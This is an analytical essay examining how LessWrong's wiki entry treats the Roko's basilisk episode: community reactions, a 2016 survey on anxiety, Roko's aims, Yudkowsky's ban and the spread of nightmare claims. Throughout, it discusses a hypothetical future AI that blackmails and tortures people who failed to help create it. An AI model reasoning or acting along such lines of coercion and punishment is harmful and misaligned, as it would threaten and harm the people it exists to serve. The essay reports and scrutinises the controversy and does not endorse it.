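According to the entry's summary, LessWrong's users "broadly rejected" Roko's argument. The comments under the original post mostly support this. RationalWiki's editors, who were critical of the site, found extensive refutations there. Yudkowsky pointed out in the thread that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. But according to the same editors, other commenters complained that merely reading the post had made the AI more likely to punish them.

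After the deletion, some people who had read the post defended the ban. One user begged others to stop reading about it, then repeated the plea in a simple cipher. Another wrote that the post "struck me as dangerous" and described an extremely bad but unlikely harm and a lesser one that, judging by the post itself, had already happened. The lesser harm was presumably the nightmares Roko had mentioned. Other users were furious at losing a post over what one called an "infinitesimal far-fetched chance" of an AI going wrong.

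In December 2010 a user who had avoided reading the post listed from memory Yudkowsky, Roko, Vladimir Nesov and Alicorn as supporting the censorship, and David Gerard, waitingforgodel and Vaniver as opposing it. Jack joined the opponents and thought Tim Tyler would too. Counting Tyler, that made it five to four against the censorship.

Nine people are a poor sample of a forum. A person could also reject Roko's argument and still support the ban, and Yudkowsky later said he had done both. Another user in the thread rated the danger "very low" and expected well over half of the site to agree, if only because newcomers had no particular reason to think otherwise.

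Late that year, a researcher who had been Roko's roommate in Oxford gave a better-informed opinion. He said that Roko had based the post on garbled versions of his own work. He thought there were "some pretty good reasons" to expect the information to do most readers more harm than good, because it had a small probability of a high impact, though he called this estimate unstable. So at least one person who knew the theory well did not dismiss the whole subject.

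The commenter anon85 made a similar distinction under Bensinger's announcement of the entry. The commenter agreed that essentially nobody accepted the argument exactly as Roko presented it, but said that many users had thought "something along these lines was plausible", and that Yudkowsky had thought it plausible enough to ban. Bensinger replied that LessWrong's members did hold unusual views about AI and decision theory, and that some criticism of the basilisk was aimed at those views. He objected to the picture of a community that panicked over obscure ideas or used the basilisk to scare people into donating. His complaint about the press coverage was fair, but it didn't answer anon85's question about how many people had taken some variant seriously.

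At least one person in the same comments, a user called turchin, endorsed a mild version of the basilisk in which a future AI rewards people who helped make the world safer, perhaps by resurrecting them first, and punishes nobody.

The entry relies mainly on Gwern, who reported that "only a few" members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. This was one member's impression, but a 2013 complaint by Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute, supports it. Anissimov said people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". He was evidently a believer of some kind and thought he was in the minority.

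Bensinger went further and wrote that no outside source had cited any evidence of serious concern apart from the moderation itself. That claim was too strong by March 2021 at the latest. By then, RationalWiki's article linked to an example on LessWrong of someone in distress, and its editors had private emails from worried readers, though nobody else can check those. This is evidence of a sort, but the entry's sentence was unchanged in 2026.

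While the ban was still in force, a user defending the site regretted that he couldn't recall any survey on the question. The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which also covered people who had moved to related blogs and forums, finally asked, "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?"

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 142 | 8.8% |
| Yes, but only as part of worrying in general | 189 | 11.8% |
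| No | 1,275 | 79.4% |

About one respondent in five had felt some anxiety, which is more than "only a few" might suggest. But the respondents chose to take part, and anyone the subject had driven away for good was unlikely to be among them. Many may also have learned of the basilisk through Slate or xkcd rather than on the forum, and the word "ever" would include people who worried only briefly. Most importantly, a person can be anxious about an argument while thinking it is probably wrong, so the survey can't show how many people accepted Roko's reasoning. Still, the survey, which the entry doesn't mention, makes it hard to treat the distress as pure invention.

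There is one well-documented case of a stronger conviction. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the blogger Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. She had written that she came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she persisted in trying to save the world. This almost reverses Roko's threat, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little. Her writing isn't evidence of how users reacted in July 2010, but it shows that a related argument could convince someone long after most of the forum had lost interest in the original.

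### What Roko was arguing for

Many retellings present the basilisk as a pitch for donations. Bensinger wrote that "the opposite is true", and his best evidence is an exchange under the original post. Gerard objected that threats of torture would produce a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" at the gates of Yudkowsky's institute rather than more money. Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He then asked for CEV to be replaced.

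Bensinger explained the misreading as a confusion between "P implies Q" and "P, therefore Q". Roko had argued that if people build an AI that follows CEV, it will punish donors who gave too little. A reader might conclude that donors had better give more, or that nobody should build the AI, which Bensinger said was Roko's view. Bensinger said a person can assert "P implies Q" to argue against P, on the premise that Q is false. That doesn't quite fit Roko, who thought the punishment might well happen and was bad enough to justify a change of design. But the distinction matters because, as Bensinger pointed out, trying to extort money with a bad argument is a much more serious charge than owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

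In 2015, RationalWiki's article introduced the basilisk as "an argument used to try and suggest" that people should adopt certain beliefs about the singularity or even donate money. Bensinger also objected that nobody had ever produced an example of a person using it that way. He suspected that other outlets had picked up the claim from RationalWiki and from each other. Business Insider had told its readers that they "better help the robots make the world a better place".

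By March 2021 RationalWiki's editors had dropped the words "an argument used to". In the newer version, the basilisk "resembles" Pascal's wager in suggesting that people should weigh punishment against reward and, as a result, accept these ideas or support them financially. This wording no longer implies that anybody was using the argument to raise money, though it still describes it as an argument for donating. The editors also acknowledged that part of Roko's motive was to point out a possible flaw in CEV. The LessWrong entry records only their earlier belief that Roko meant to promote Yudkowsky's programme, so its readers don't learn that RationalWiki later came to agree with most of Bensinger's reading.

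Still, "the opposite is true" goes too far. Roko called his post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden", and the solution he offered was the lottery ticket, which is advice for people who expect the threat to be real and want to satisfy it cheaply. The call to abandon CEV came in the comments. The entry says Roko's "conclusion" was that nobody should ever build such an AI, but a person who read only the post would have found a plan for buying lottery tickets. The entry omits that plan, so its readers can't see the difference.

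The roommate's recollections suggest why Roko was thinking about donors. The two had often discussed how much personal harm a person would really accept to help distant strangers. The roommate thought Roko talked too much about saving the world as his main motive, and told him to scale back his claims to match what he would actually do. The post about the "altruist's burden", with hell for the least generous half of donors, seems like something a person with that worry would write.

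Bensinger was puzzled by Roko's motives too. In a later comment he pointed out that, by Roko's own reasoning, the AI couldn't blackmail anyone who had never heard of the idea, so publishing it made little sense unless Roko didn't take it very seriously. He suggested that Roko might have wanted an argument shocking enough to get through to readers who usually dismissed ordinary objections to utilitarianism. This is guesswork. Roko gave a simpler explanation in December 2010, writing that he "hadn't thought it through" when he posted and later realized he had said more than he should have.

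None of this means Roko was trying to raise money. Bensinger was right about that charge, which mattered most, but he made the post seem simpler than it was.

### Why Yudkowsky banned the subject

According to the entry, Yudkowsky imposed the ban "as part of a general site policy against spreading potential information hazards". The entry also reprints his angry 2010 reply and his calmer 2014 explanation, which don't fully match.

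In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky told Roko in capitals not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because such thinking was "the only possible thing which gives them a motive to follow through". He said he was banning the post to spare people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to act against anyone foolish enough to imagine them in sufficient detail. He doubted that anyone that foolish knew the sufficient detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself. He explained to readers who wondered about the capitals that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

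In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him "for a fraction of a second" that Roko's post might be correct. He thought no AI that followed CEV would behave as the post described, and he had automatically set that part aside. He feared that "some unknown variant" might survive the obvious objections. He saw no reason to leave the post up, however improbable the danger, because he thought nobody could benefit from reading about any version. He admitted that he had failed to make this clear at the time and called that an error.

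A suspicious reader could think the second account was invented after the embarrassment. One commenter on LessWrong, who quoted neither text at length, found the innocuous later explanation "very different" from the original. It is certainly neater than what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, when he did not distinguish Roko's scenario from its possible variants and wrote that careless thought might actually bring about blackmail by superintelligences.

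But evidence from before the press coverage supports the later account. Late in 2010, Roko's old roommate wrote that Yudkowsky had already held views about the issue before the post appeared. The roommate described the issue as "more general, and not about screwed-up FAI attempts" (FAI is Friendly AI). This is close to what Yudkowsky said four years later, and it comes from someone who thought the deletion had been a mistake and said that Yudkowsky recognized this too.

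When Yudkowsky removed the post, he left a notice on LessWrong that also helps to settle what he believed, though the entry omits it. He wrote that the harm to readers would be enough to justify the removal "even if all issues discussed failed to be true, which is hopefully the case". This supports the idea that the ban was a precaution, because it didn't depend on Roko being right. But the word "hopefully" suggests that Yudkowsky didn't regard every version of the danger as absurd.

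On the fairest reading, Yudkowsky rejected Roko's argument but thought there was a small chance that a related idea was dangerous. RationalWiki's first anonymous editor was therefore wrong to infer that Yudkowsky and his users accepted the argument. But a ban of this kind does give outsiders some evidence of belief, since people don't usually take precautions against what they consider impossible. Even regulars couldn't tell how much danger Yudkowsky saw. The user who had counted the two camps in December offered to give Yudkowsky's institute $50 if he would say whether he had lowered his estimate of the danger.

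Under Bensinger's announcement, ChristianKl defended this sort of caution by comparing it to computer security, where a good engineer adds protection even when no hole in the code is visible. Anon85 answered that a good engineer would ask many experts to inspect the code, and that keeping it secret makes mistakes harder to find. ChristianKl replied that if nobody needs the code, the safe course is not to run it. The comparison works for the first deletion, when Yudkowsky had hours to decide, but much less well for the five years that followed, when there was plenty of time for inspection and copies of the post were all over the internet.

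#### The "general site policy"

There is little sign that any such policy existed before July 2010. Yudkowsky cited none in his reply or in the notice. He ended the notice with "KILLTHREAD", an old command for closing discussions on SL4, an earlier mailing list. In 2014 he appealed to "obvious common sense" and a general procedure he had thought everyone would recognize, rather than to a site policy.

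The roommate's comments make an earlier policy even less likely. He tried for about half an hour to think of another topic with the same features and couldn't. Yudkowsky had once asked members not to discuss AI, so that the new forum could establish its focus on rationality, and had also asked them to back off from arguments about gender, but he hadn't deleted anything to enforce either request. Leaving aside spam, threats and similar cases, the roommate was willing to bet $500 against $50 that no other topic would be banned in the next 20 months.

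On 11 December 2010 a user called Bongo asked in the title of a LessWrong post whether the site should have a public censorship policy, which suggests it had none. Members were learning the rules by seeing what was deleted. That month waitingforgodel's *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* described an automated tool for catching deleted comments and promised a website that would show each deletion as it happened.

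A page on "toxic mindwaste" later appeared in LessWrong's wiki as part of its moderation policy. Most likely, Yudkowsky banned one post in anger, on a principle he had held privately, and the principle became site policy afterwards. The entry's wording makes the ban seem more routine than it was.

### One person's nightmares

The reports of frightened readers grew from Roko's 2010 statement that "one person at SIAI" had worried about this kind of punishment to the point of "terrible nightmares". That person was worrying before the post existed, so the post can't have been the cause.

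Yudkowsky copied Roko's sentence at the top of his angry reply, where it looks like his own, and people have misattributed it ever since. A commenter on Bensinger's announcement made this mistake, and Bensinger corrected it. IFLScience's article on the basilisk still attributes the sentence to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's deletion notice made a new and larger claim, that reading the post had caused several people "actual psychological damage". He may have heard from readers privately, but he gave no number or details. In 2012 the Observer reported a rumour that one reader had had a nervous breakdown. Two years later, Slate reported that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them "to the point of breakdown".

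For a time, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong went further, saying Yudkowsky had stated that the basilisk caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited for this and found the claim in none of them. He traced it to the Observer's rumour, though Slate's sentence seems at least as likely an origin. By March 2026, Wikipedia's separate article on the basilisk had returned to something close to the original account, in which Roko reported that "someone" had nightmares and Yudkowsky wanted to protect others.

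The person at the institute eventually gave an account too, in a private message that another LessWrong member passed on. They said they had sometimes felt anxious about acausal blackmail, simulations and related ideas, "not 'the Basilisk' particularly", as a visiting fellow in 2009–10 and earlier. They said the anxiety never amounted to a nervous breakdown, wouldn't have been very noticeable to others, and had faded about a decade before the message. The account is second-hand and anonymous, and it can't rule out harm to other readers, but it removes the only identifiable case behind the story.

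Slate's claim about several users near breakdown is still in circulation. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reprints a passage in which the commentator Carl Brown repeats it, and the blogger then asks what had "terrorized all these True Believers". Brown also quotes the entry's line about a general site policy in that passage, so he had evidently seen the page, or at least its summary. Further down, the page includes Yudkowsky's 2010 reply, which contains Roko's sentence about one person rather than several.

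The entry includes that sentence and correctly attributes it to Roko. It also includes Yudkowsky's wish to prevent nightmares and a passage from Slate that calls the basilisk a "mental health risk" for people who already accept Yudkowsky's ideas. It leaves out Slate's sentence about breakdowns, the person's later account, and Yudkowsky's own claim that some readers had come to harm. The last omission is the hardest to defend, because Yudkowsky's claim was part of the official reason for the deletion.
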